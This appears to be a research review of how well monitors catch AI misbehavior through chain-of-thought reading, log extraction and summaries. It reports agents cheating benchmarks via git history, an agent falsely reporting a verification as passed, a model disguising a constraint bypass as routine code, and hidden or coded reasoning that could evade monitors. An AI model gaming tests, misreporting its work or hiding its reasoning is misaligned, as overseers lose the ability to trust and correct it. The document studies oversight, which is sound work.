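In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. When OpenAI gave monitors more time to think, those that read the reasoning improved faster, presumably because they had more evidence to work with. But monitors did very poorly on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

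OpenAI also asked the models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, while the original reasoning was still in their context. In answering, the models were in effect generative intermediaries for their own reasoning. The follow-up questions helped the monitor in these preliminary tests, but they helped less when the monitor saw only the answers and not the new reasoning behind them.

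These are controlled tests, and OpenAI warns that the results may not carry over to misbehavior in real use. It repeated the tests for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this time with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as the monitor. Reading the reasoning still worked substantially better than reading the actions alone, but the gap was smaller because reading the reasoning worked less well than before and reading the actions alone worked better.

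| What the monitor reads, besides the task | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

The improvement in the middle row is only partly real. In two environments, Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In others, OpenAI traced the difference to the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

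How much a monitor needs the reasoning also depends on what it is looking for. OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough by themselves. It is much harder to tell from actions alone whether a model did badly on a test because it lacked the ability or because it wasn't trying.

### Reasoning that the model never writes down

Most of Astra's decline came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. An intermediary can't quote or summarize missing reasoning, so a better one would not have helped.

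Longer reasoning didn't always fix the problem. In one test, a patient's opinion included in a health question shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that opinion. Even an accurate summary of that reasoning, or a verified quote from it, would mislead the judge.

Models may do more unwritten reasoning in future. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Larger models also do more computation for each token they write, which gives them more capacity to reason without writing it down. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI found that a smaller model given more time to reason could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

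A model's architecture can also affect how informative its actions are to a monitor. In a *looped* model, the text passes through the same layers of the network several times, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small open looped models and found that actions alone were much less informative to monitors than the reasoning was. Actions could also become less informative with more loops. On a legal-judgment task, the action-only score for the smaller model fell from 93% with four loops to 32% with eight, although the larger model's stayed above 95%.

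Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a similar technique, "recurrent depth", in which a model does part of its reasoning without putting it into words. According to the article, The Information, a technology publication, first reported that Astra uses the technique. OpenAI attributes most of the drop in Astra's scores to shorter and less informative reasoning, but that doesn't establish how much the architecture contributed.

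### Three places where information gets lost

A judge who receives a poor account of a model's reasoning needs to know where the problem arose. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) provides a useful starting point by distinguishing an ideal monitor, which has perfect knowledge of the system, from a practical one. Let α(CoT) be the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the chain of thought, and α(prompt) the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. The value of the reasoning is then

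δ = α(CoT) − α(prompt).

If δ is zero, the reasoning adds nothing to the prompt for the question at hand, however carefully somebody reads it.

The same approach can separate the intermediary's losses from the others. Suppose, as an invented example, that an ideal monitor with the full reasoning would be right 90% of the time. An actual monitor is right 82% of the time with the same text and 74% with only a summary. The first 10 points are lost because the model never wrote the information down. The actual monitor loses another 8 because it misses information that is in the text. The last 8 are lost because it reads the summary instead of the full text, and only these are due to the intermediary.

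A monitor can do better with a summary or extracts than with the full text if the full text is long or confusing enough. An ideal monitor never would, because it could produce either one itself. Researchers reported in 2026 that passing selected excerpts to a second model improved detection in most of the settings they tested, but not all. Removing distractions can therefore help a monitor more than losing evidence hurts it. A developer would have to test whether extraction helps for each combination of models and tasks, using cases where the right answer is known.

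### What developers show outsiders

Few people outside the leading companies can make such comparisons, because they can't read the full reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its current models, states that customers never receive the raw chain of thought but can get a summary written by a different model. OpenAI and Google also offer only summaries, according to *Reasoning models* and *Gemini thinking*. The Chinese company DeepSeek does provide the chain of thought itself, and its *Thinking Mode* explains how to retrieve it.

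| Developer | Models named in the documentation | What customers can read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models up to Fable 5.2 | A summary; most newer models return no text unless the customer asks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 and others | A summary, if the customer asks |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | A summary, if the customer asks |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | The chain of thought |

Published tables disagree about which companies show a model's full reasoning, probably in part because the rules have changed from one model to the next. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Customers who needed the full text from Claude 4 could contact the sales team. When Anthropic launched Claude 4, it said that most chains of thought were short enough to display in full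 and that only about 5% needed condensing.

Developers give several reasons for withholding the full text. Anthropic's documentation mentions only "preventing misuse". OpenAI's current documentation gives no reason, but *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the company's first reasoning model, o1, cites the user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. Hiding the text stops outsiders from monitoring it, but OpenAI argued that a chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if the model can express its thoughts freely. The company therefore didn't want to train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and didn't want to show users reasoning that might be unacceptable.

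This argument has some merit. If developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked good to customers, they would probably get reasoning that looked good. A summary lets the company leave the record unchanged and clean up only what customers see. But customers then depend on an intermediary they can't check, because the summary has no locators and they don't have the record. Anthropic sends customers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, but only so that they can return it and let the model continue where it stopped.

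The companies' own monitors can have better access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes internal monitoring of Astra that covers everything the model does, including its chain of thought. Among outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute could also read Astra's raw reasoning, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read it for two days of a three-day evaluation.

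Even this access did not cover every relevant model. Apollo measured how often Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested and found a rate of 41.1% at one of the highest reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Sol was the natural comparison, but Apollo had no access to its reasoning and had to use the older GPT-5.5, whose rate was 27.7%.

### Scoring honesty from a summary

Researchers without such access sometimes use summaries to study whether models are honest about their reasoning. William Walden's *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) concludes that models can deny having used hints in multiple-choice questions even when experiments show that they did. One of the models it tests is Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose reasoning Anthropic provides to customers as a summary. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, the model may never have mentioned it, or the summarizer may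 have dropped it.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the share of cases in which the full reasoning acknowledges the hint, *r* the share of those acknowledgments that survive in the summary, and *f* the share of the remaining cases in which the summarizer wrongly adds one. The researcher will observe acknowledgments in a share

*m* = *hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*

of the summaries. If the summarizer never adds an acknowledgment, *f* is zero and *h* = *m*/*r*. Suppose the researcher finds acknowledgments in 40% of summaries. If the summarizer keeps them all, the model's true rate is 40%. If it keeps half, the true rate is 80%. The researcher can't tell these cases apart without knowing *r*, and measuring *r* requires the full reasoning.

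Collecting more summaries won't reduce the error, because it is systematic. The error can also distort comparisons between models. A model that returns its full reasoning, such as DeepSeek's, may look more honest than one whose reasoning passes through a summarizer, even if both acknowledge hints equally often. This problem doesn't affect statements in a model's final answer, which researchers can read in full.

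The way the summaries work creates further distortions. In Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, so an early acknowledgment may be more likely to be kept than a late one. Sometimes the summary is missing. *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese page of Google's documentation, tells developers to expect reasoning blocks with no summary. In an OpenAI forum post, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a user showed that the o3 model had returned an empty summary when asked for a detailed one. A researcher who counted such blanks as dishonesty would be attributing the service's behavior to the model.

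Asking a model to reason in its visible answer doesn't solve the problem. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* found that such reasoning is not a direct substitute for hidden reasoning.

Researchers can avoid the summarizer by studying models that expose their reasoning. OpenAI did this when it compared its own models with others in 2025, choosing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking because it could read their full chains of thought. This comparison doesn't show how much information is lost in summaries of other models' reasoning. A developer could find out by adding a condition to OpenAI's evaluations in which the monitor reads the same summary customers see. None of the three conditions in the Astra tests includes such a summary.

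### What paraphrase does well

The full text is often hard for a human judge to read. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who examined a chain of thought that contained errors. Several complained that it was too long or had no summary. Others couldn't connect its conclusions to its premises because the model kept revising earlier steps. The participants wanted a shorter version that highlighted the key assumptions and turning points. The sample is small, but these complaints would be familiar to anyone who has read many chains of thought.

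Summaries can also hide errors in a model's reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a model calculates the number of years between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025, but its reasoning gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990. A summary such as "the model subtracted the launch year from 2025" would be correct and concise but would not reveal the mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore built a tool that shows an overview of the reasoning and flags doubtful steps, but lets the user open the original text. In interviews, 16 users found that it helped them understand the reasoning and locate errors. This mixed design keeps much of the convenience of a summary without requiring the reader to rely on it alone.

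Paraphrasing can also remove information that a text carries in its wording rather than its meaning. A model could in principle use particular words or punctuation as a private code, like the comma that a selector could use to signal a favorable beer review. Rewording the passage would probably destroy the code, whereas an exact quotation would preserve it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested whether the wording of a model's reasoning carries hidden information. They had a model reword the beginning of a chain of thought, then let the original model continue from the new version. If the original model had needed information hidden in the wording, its answers should have become less accurate. Accuracy hardly changed on nearly all the tasks, which suggests that the model was relying on the meaning. But the test came before developers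 began training models specifically to reason at length, and that training might encourage a private shorthand.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, studied paraphrase as a filter. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even the best codes they found to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. That is a large reduction from the roughly 1,000 bits in a kilobyte of ordinary English, at the earlier estimate of one bit per character, but it is still enough to signal a verdict.

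Later evidence gives little sign that current models use such codes, so the filter may protect against a danger that does not exist yet. Fabien Roger's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) found that training on reworded versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning worked about as well as training on the originals. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

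A filter's effect also depends on whether the model receives the filtered text. In Lanham's test, the model had to continue from the reworded text, so it lost any information in the original wording. Anthropic's summaries go only to the customer, not to the model. They might keep a coded message from reaching a reader, but they wouldn't stop the model from using a code in its own reasoning.

The wording of a model's reasoning is sometimes evidence in itself. In one of OpenAI's coding tests, Astra often described a workaround as normal code organization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. A summarizer that tends to use neutral language might write "reorganized the code" in both cases, whereas an extract from Sol's reasoning would have kept the admission.

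## Experiments on finding and checking evidence in agent logs

An agent's log contains what its tools did and returned as well as what the agent wrote about its work, so a reviewer can check the agent's account against the tool records, but must first find the relevant lines. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 logs of web-browsing agents and marked every step a user would need to verify the agent's answer. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps per task, of which only 3.1 were needed for verification. The rest were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches and scrolling. The marking took about 20 hours, even though the logs were short.

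### Keeping the words and changing the order

Sun and colleagues designed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG) to bring related pieces of evidence together without rewriting them. For an agent's log, it works in four steps:

1. Software cuts the log into *evidence units*. Each paragraph the agent wrote is a unit, and each tool call forms a unit with its result. Every unit keeps its original text, an identifier and its location in the log.
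2. The software groups units from the same activity into a *behavior*, which contains what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent replied. It relies on explicit links, such as the identifier that connects a tool call to its result.
3. It groups behaviors by task and records connections between tasks, for example where one refers back to another.
4. A monitor reads the result task by task, decides which of the agent's decisions the user should confirm, and cites the units that support its finding.

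Only the last step uses a language model, so the earlier steps cannot invent evidence, although the software can still group units badly. In the example of the altered test, the software should group the request to repair the program, the edit from 12 to 15 and the sentence "All tests now pass" into one behavior, even though thousands of lines could separate them in the original log.

EBG mostly rearranges logs, leaving out little except opening system instructions and user messages that led to no activity. It is more selective with code. The software ranks files by how well they match the task description, and the monitor chooses from that list. The software then shows the original code of the functions that match the description and of any functions directly connected to them.

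### Three tests for monitors

Sun and colleagues tested EBG on a benchmark with three parts of 100 cases each. In the first part, they deleted 484 requirements from software project descriptions. The monitor had to find behavior that the code still implemented but the description no longer mentioned.

In the second part, they left the descriptions unchanged and made five small changes to each program's behavior. For example, a program that was supposed to score answers by exact match might accept any answer with a similar meaning. The programs still passed all their existing tests. The researchers wrote an extra test for each change to confirm that it altered the program's behavior.

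Only the third part uses agents' logs, which come from real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor received the log up to the objection and had to identify the decision the agent should have asked the user to confirm.

Eight models acted as monitors, with their reasoning switched off or set to low. Each worked once with EBG and once with the original material. For the logs, the original material was the complete history; for code, the monitor could search and read the source files. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, on scales from 0 to 1:

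| Task | Finding the evidence, original material | Finding the evidence, EBG | Identifying the requirement, change or decision, original material | Identifying the requirement, change or decision, EBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements | 0.501 | 0.569 | 0.456 | 0.505 |
| Silently changed code | 0.464 | 0.671 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Decisions in agents' logs | 0.550 | 0.610 | 0.480 | 0.493 |

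The biggest improvement was in locating silently changed code. The score measures how well the lines a monitor reports overlap with the lines that changed. If *A* is the set of changed lines and *B* the set of reported lines, the overlap is

2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|).

If lines 10 to 13 changed and the monitor reports lines 12 to 17, the two sets share two lines, so the score for that change is 2 × 2 / (4 + 6) = 0.4. The score is 0 if the monitor names the wrong file or function.

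GPT-5.6 Sol located the changes much better with EBG but was no better at explaining them. Two language models graded the explanations, and one gave slightly higher scores with EBG while the other gave slightly lower ones. The scoring may hide some progress, because a monitor gets full marks for a program only if it explains all five changes correctly, half marks for four, and nothing for three or fewer. Across all eight monitors, EBG raised the location score by 0.05 to 0.23 and the explanation score by at most 0.045.

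Sun and colleagues compared EBG only with the original material, not with summaries, so the results can't show whether monitors do better with original wording than with a paraphrase. The gain on real logs was also modest. GPT-5.6 Sol cited at least one correct unit in 61 of 100 sessions with EBG, compared with 55 when it read the complete history.

Arranging the evidence may matter more as logs get longer. Sun and colleagues divided the sessions into thirds by length for three of the monitors. Given the complete history, these monitors cited a correct unit in an average of 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% in the longest. EBG raised the average in the longest third by about 11 percentage points. The longest history was about 327,000 tokens, but some of the coding logs described earlier are several times that length.

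### Missing the point with the evidence in view

Sun and colleagues also examined why three of the monitors failed when using EBG. In the test on agents' logs, the monitor had been shown the decisive events in every failure. This is partly because EBG leaves out so little of a log. But even in the code tests, where EBG is more selective, the monitor had been shown the relevant code in about 70% to 80% of failures.

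Better selection could not have prevented these failures. The monitors all used little or no reasoning, so more of it might have helped. An explanation of why a passage matters might also help, but a strictly extractive intermediary can't provide one.

Every session in the main tests contained something to find, so those tests could not measure how often a monitor raises false alarms about harmless sessions. A smaller test mixed 50 sessions in which the agent should have consulted the user with 50 in which it had no need to. With EBG, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the first group but also 84% of the second, which would make its warnings nearly useless. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16% with EBG, compared with 46% and 36% with the complete history, so EBG improved both figures for this monitor.

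In five case studies, the researchers added EBG to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so that Codex would review its own work. One task required a live check that a program could reach an outside service. All four checks passed, but the program had reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex reported that the verification had passed when it worked without the review, but with the review it found the stored response and told the user that the live connection remained unverified.

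An intermediary makes a similar error when it quotes "All tests now pass" without finding out why they pass. The review tool also gave Codex checklists and prompted it to inspect evidence before reporting, and each case had only one run per condition, so the case studies can't show how much EBG itself contributed.

### Summaries as an index

EBG preserves the agent's wording because the monitor needs it as evidence. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) removes much of the wording to find kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought to look for.

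Zhong and colleagues started from a failure by a model judge. SWE-bench is a test in which coding agents repair known software bugs. Some agents used the command "git log" to search a project's history, found the official repair and copied it. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after reading a report that described the trick.

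Hodoscope therefore leaves the decision to a person and tries to show them the most unusual behavior first. A model summarizes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The instructions forbid names of files, functions and projects, so that the same kind of action in different projects gets nearly the same summary. If the action failed, the summary must mention it.

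Software then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and compares groups of runs, such as runs by different models. For group *g* and point *p* on the map, it calculates

Δ(*p*) = *f*_g(*p*) − the average of *f*(*p*) over the other groups,

where *f* is how densely a group's actions cover that part of the map. A high value means that one group does something often that the others rarely do. The reviewer can click on any point in such an area and read the original action.

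The software ranks the actions for reviewers who prefer a list. It favors actions that are in high-value areas and far from the ones it has already picked, so the reviewer doesn't have to read many versions of the same command.

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software projects and asks agents to rewrite it. The projects' version histories still contained the removed code, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, stood out on Hodoscope's map for reading them. After the maintainers removed the histories, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, while four other models lost between 12 and 13 points each. The scores look like fractions of 16 tasks, so each of those four models probably lost two tasks, but the drop for MiniMax-M2.5 is too large to dismiss as noise.

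Zhong and colleagues measured how far down the ranked list a reviewer would have to read to reach the first clear case of cheating, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Benchmark | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without summaries | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Summaries helped on all three benchmarks, and without them the method was no better than random order on SWE-bench. This is probably because the original commands are full of project-specific names, so software that compares them tends to group actions by project instead of by what the agent was doing. Writing the summaries didn't require an especially good model. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them and a different model compared them, the first clear case still appeared by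 fourth place on average.

This is good evidence for using generative summaries to decide what to read, but it doesn't show that they are reliable enough to replace the record. In the altered-test example, the summary might be "Changed an expected value in a test, for matching the program's output." This is accurate enough to place the action near similar ones, but it omits both numbers, and the motive is the summarizer's guess. A reviewer would have to open the original action to judge whether the change was honest.

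The measurements also assume that the reviewer recognizes cheating on sight. In the case studies, the researchers were the reviewers. They needed less than ten minutes for each discovery and inspected at most 12 actions. Hodoscope works best when one group misbehaves more than the others, so a trick that every model uses equally often would not stand out. A one-time event, such as a single deleted backup, would not stand out either.

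Actions found this way can serve as examples for an automatic monitor, but they don't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six original actions, with comments on why they were cheating, to a monitor's instructions for ImpossibleBench. They measured how often the monitor rated a cheating run as more suspicious than an honest one. The rate rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 97% to 93% for GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger monitor. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have narrowed the stronger model's attention to the kinds of cheating shown.

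### Checking claims one at a time

An intermediary may find evidence and still draw a false conclusion from it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that checks each claim before anything can depend on it. SAURON reviews an agent's work against a list of criteria and marks each one as met or unmet. It can inspect both the log and the final state of the agent's environment, including any files the agent produced.

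A model called the investigator searches the log and the files with queries that return only a limited amount of text. When it finds something relevant, it submits a claim with two attachments. One is a source locator, and the other is an evidence type from a list of twelve, such as "a value in the environment" or "the order of two events". Software retrieves the material at the locator, and the evidence type helps determine what happens next:

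- If the claim is exact, software checks it mechanically. It can compare a stored value, confirm that a file exists or check which of two events came first.
- If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model call checks it. This checker sees only the claim and the cited material, without the investigator's earlier reasoning, and must reject any claim that goes beyond the source.
- If the software can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim.

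When a claim fails, the investigator receives the reason and can revise the claim. When the investigator proposes a verdict on a criterion, another component accepts the verdict only if the verified claims support it. SAURON then saves a receipt that lists those claims and their locators, so a person can trace the verdict back to the record.

Sanayei and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to track their February spending and update a report on their savings for a house. The agent replies, "Done—report updated." One criterion requires the report's Amazon total to match the account data the agent retrieved. The investigator finds a total of $1,147 in the saved report, which is $685.48 less than the $1,832.48 in the account data. The account data appears only in the log. After the claims pass their checks, SAURON marks the criterion as unmet.

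The error appears only when someone compares two sources, so a verified quote of the agent's reply would not have revealed it. SAURON therefore requires a claim about a discrepancy to cite both sources.

The evidence types also include things that did not happen, which a strictly extractive intermediary can't quote. To confirm that an agent never used a certain tool, software checks every tool call in the log, not just the investigator's search results. But this check only covers which tools the agent used. It wouldn't show that the agent in the altered-test example never edited the program, because that agent used an editing tool on the test file. Comparing the program before and after the agent's work would show whether it had changed.

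The checker should reject claims that are too broad, such as a claim that all tests passed when the agent ran only those in one folder. For criteria that contain words such as "all" or "every", SAURON also separately checks whether the verified claims cover every case. By default, this second check runs only when the investigator handles at least eight criteria together.

### How much the checks help

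Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant. People had judged 2,586 criteria for these tasks and found about 30% unmet. The main measure was F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of SAURON's "unmet" verdicts that were right with the share of unmet criteria that it caught.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, SAURON scored 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the next best systems, Gandalf and Archipelago. SAURON cost 23% less to run than Gandalf and far less than Archipelago. It also scored higher than the other systems with each of the seven remaining models tested.

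This comparison doesn't show how much the claim checks contributed, because neither Gandalf nor Archipelago could read the log. Sanayei and colleagues therefore removed parts of SAURON one at a time and tested each version on a smaller set of 860 criteria.

| Version | Change in F1 | Cost relative to full SAURON |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the log | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole log given to the investigator | +0.01 | 3.03 |
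| No claim checks | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| No model check of interpretive claims | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| Model check for exact claims too, in place of the mechanical check | 0.00 | 1.01 |

Access to the log mattered five times as much as checking claims. Without access, the investigator could not find evidence that existed only in the log, such as the account data in the spending example.

Removing all the claim checks lowered the score by 0.03, and removing only the model check of interpretive claims lowered it by the same amount. The whole measured benefit of checking therefore came from interpretive claims. Mechanical checks can still be useful. Exact claims were fairly rare in this set, and the model checked them well when it had to. Mechanical checks also give the same result every time, and an agent can't get past them with persuasive wording.

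A drop of 0.03 is small in absolute terms, but the full system was only 0.04 short of a perfect score. SAURON costs 40% less to run without the checks, so whether they are worth the money depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

Giving the investigator the whole log improved the score by only 0.01 and tripled the cost. Limited queries therefore lost very little useful evidence here. But the logs in the main test were short, with a median of 53 events. A search through thousands of events would be more likely to miss something.

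In another test, the researchers planted faults in some records and compared them with matching clean records. For example, they added a claim about something the agent had never done, or removed a tool call that a criterion required. SAURON detected 97% of the planted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean records. When given the full log, Gandalf detected 74% with 7% false alarms, and Autorubric, a simpler grader, detected 84% with 13% false alarms.

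Access to the whole log was clearly not enough for these competing systems. However, they differ from SAURON in many ways besides claim checking, and Autorubric couldn't inspect the final state. The researchers designed the faults, so the results also don't show how well SAURON would work against an agent that had learned to deceive it.

SAURON's verdicts differed from the human verdicts on 65 of the 2,586 criteria in the main test. All but three of these differences were about how to interpret the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. In 34 of those 62 cases, SAURON applied the wording or a single clause more literally than people did. Clearer criteria might resolve such differences, but better evidence would not.

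Like other systems that judge a claim only from its cited passage, the checker can't detect what the investigator left out. It is also a language model, and Sanayei and colleagues warn that text the agent wrote to influence a reviewer could still mislead it.

### People checking a web agent's work

SAURON gives a verdict and keeps its evidence for anyone who wants to check it, whereas HANSEL, the tool for web agents mentioned earlier, makes the evidence easy to inspect and leaves the verdict to the user. GPT-5.4 reads the log and picks the pages that the agent relied on, and passages or settings on those pages. HANSEL then opens the live pages, repeats the agent's searches and filters, and highlights what the model picked.

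An ordinary link often loses this context. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent searches in Highland Park by mistake. A link may lead to the front page of the apartment site, and the user would have to repeat the search to check the answer. HANSEL shows the page with the agent's settings still in place, so the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the same page.

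Zhang and colleagues compared the selections of HANSEL's model with those of human annotators. The model found 86% of the pages that users would need, and 80% of the pages it picked were relevant. Of 532 highlighted passages, 84% were valid. HANSEL is meant to extract passages, but some of the invalid ones didn't appear on the page at all, because the model had mistaken its own reasoning for page content. Matching each passage against the page would have caught these fabrications.

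Fourteen people then used HANSEL and a simpler interface to check an agent's answers to eight questions, half of which the agent had answered wrongly. The simpler interface showed the answer and links to the pages the agent had visited. Both interfaces included the full log.

| | Links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
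| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

HANSEL saved time and made the work feel easier. It may also have improved accuracy. The difference was only two answers in each group and was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real effect.

Participants' confidence increased much more clearly than their accuracy. With HANSEL, people still gave a wrong answer in nearly a third of the cases where the agent was wrong, even though they had the relevant pages in front of them. Some participants checked that the agent had taken the expected steps and accepted its answer without checking whether those steps were correct. The monitors that Sun and colleagues tested also missed problems when the evidence was in view.

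An empty selection can also be informative. One agent, asked to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, answered from memory without consulting any page. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for such an answer, which should make a user suspicious. A fluent summary of the agent's reasoning could easily hide the lack of evidence.

### Agents that trust other agents' summaries

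In many systems, the judge that receives a summary is another agent. A main agent may hand parts of a job to *sub-agents*, which read the material and report back. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a report contains a false claim.

The researchers asked 14 models to summarize sets of three documents. The models could call a sub-agent for each document, which returned a five-sentence summary and none of the original text. The documents were nineteenth-century novels and scientific papers, some published after the models' training data ended. In one condition, the researchers replaced a main claim in the summary with a false one. For example, they changed a summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, to describe a design based on convolution instead of attention.

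On average, the models repeated the false claim in 40% of cases. The rate ranged from 22.5% for one version of Gemma 4 to 61.4% for a smaller version. When the researchers added a false claim and left the original claims intact, the models repeated the false one in 27% of cases on average.

The models could have recognized some of these errors. Yang and colleagues found that even on items each model usually got right without help, the models repeated the false claim 27% of the time. They were more likely to repeat false claims about recent papers than about older ones, presumably because they had less knowledge to check the summary against.

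These rates may understate how much the models trusted the summaries, because a model that condenses three documents leaves out many claims simply to save space. Yang and colleagues also had models use a sub-agent's report to answer questions about long documents, where a false claim in the report could decide the answer. The models adopted the false claim 95% of the time, and 92% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without the report.

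The researchers then gave six of the models extra instructions for handling doubtful reports.

| Instruction | False claims repeated | Accuracy with correct summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 68.1% |
| Compare reports with what you know | 29.3% | 63.7% |
| Verify conflicting reports with more tool calls | 35.2% | 69.9% |
| Tell the user about conflicts | 38.0% | 66.4% |

Comparing reports with existing knowledge prevented the most errors, but it also made models less accurate when the summaries were correct. Verifying conflicts did not have this drawback, but it reduced false claims by less than four points. If a sub-agent returns only summaries, the main agent has little to verify them with, even if it queries the sub-agent repeatedly.

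The 14 models did not include the strongest available, so newer ones might be more skeptical. Yang and colleagues tested four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, only in a similar experiment with web searches, where the models adopted about half of the plausible false results. The study did not include sub-agents that return quotations or source locators, so it measures the danger of relying on an unsupported summary but not how much of that danger an extractive or mixed design would remove.

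## Summaries in deployed monitoring systems

Anthropic has described two systems that use model-written summaries to help its staff monitor how customers use Claude. The first reports on each user's activity, and the second, Clio, looks for patterns across many users. In both, authorized staff can trace a suspicious summary back to the original conversation, which the agents in the sub-agent experiments could not do.

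### From single interactions to a report on a user

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company expected some kinds of misuse, such as spam and fraud, but also wanted to catch kinds that nobody had anticipated. The usual safeguard is a classifier, a model trained to recognize particular harms, which reduces each interaction to a score. Anthropic used classifiers as well, but added the method that Sumers and colleagues call hierarchical summarization. It has four stages:

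1. A model summarizes each interaction, including any images, in a few hundred tokens.
2. A model combines these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report that lists the types of activity, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. As part of the report, the model assigns a harm rating. Its instructions define several levels of harm and give examples of each.
4. The ratings determine which reports people review. If a reviewer confirms a violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

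Summaries can let a model review many interactions at once. For example, 300 interactions of 200,000 tokens each total 60 million tokens, while summaries of 300 tokens each total 90,000, which a model can read in one pass.

### Why reviewers also read a random sample

A reviewer starts with the report on the user. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the interactions it cites and also a random sample.

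The cited interactions can't show whether the report's overall description is accurate, because the model that wrote the report also chose the citations. Suppose a report describes an account with 300 interactions as mostly posting spam, and cites five examples. It could cite the same five whether spam made up 270 of the interactions or only six. A random sample of ten would usually distinguish the two cases. If 270 were spam, the reviewer would expect about nine in the sample, whereas if only six were, the sample would contain none about four times in five.

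The citations are still necessary. If only six of the 300 interactions are harmful, a reviewer who relied on the random sample would usually miss all of them, while a good summarizer could cite them.

A more serious limitation is that reviewers draw the random sample only after a report has raised suspicion. If the summaries make a harmful account look innocent, the reviewer has no reason to open the originals. Sumers and colleagues compared the harm ratings with reviewers' decisions and adjusted the instructions to improve the ratings. But a reviewer's decision to dismiss a report after reading nothing else is weak evidence that the account was harmless. Anthropic could measure such misses by sampling accounts with low ratings, but people would then have to read the private activity of users nobody suspects.

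### Patterns that no single interaction shows

An exact quotation from any one interaction with a click farm would tell the judge almost nothing. A report could state that the user had clicked on hundreds of advertisements on unrelated sites and had never done anything else there, which no single line in the record shows.

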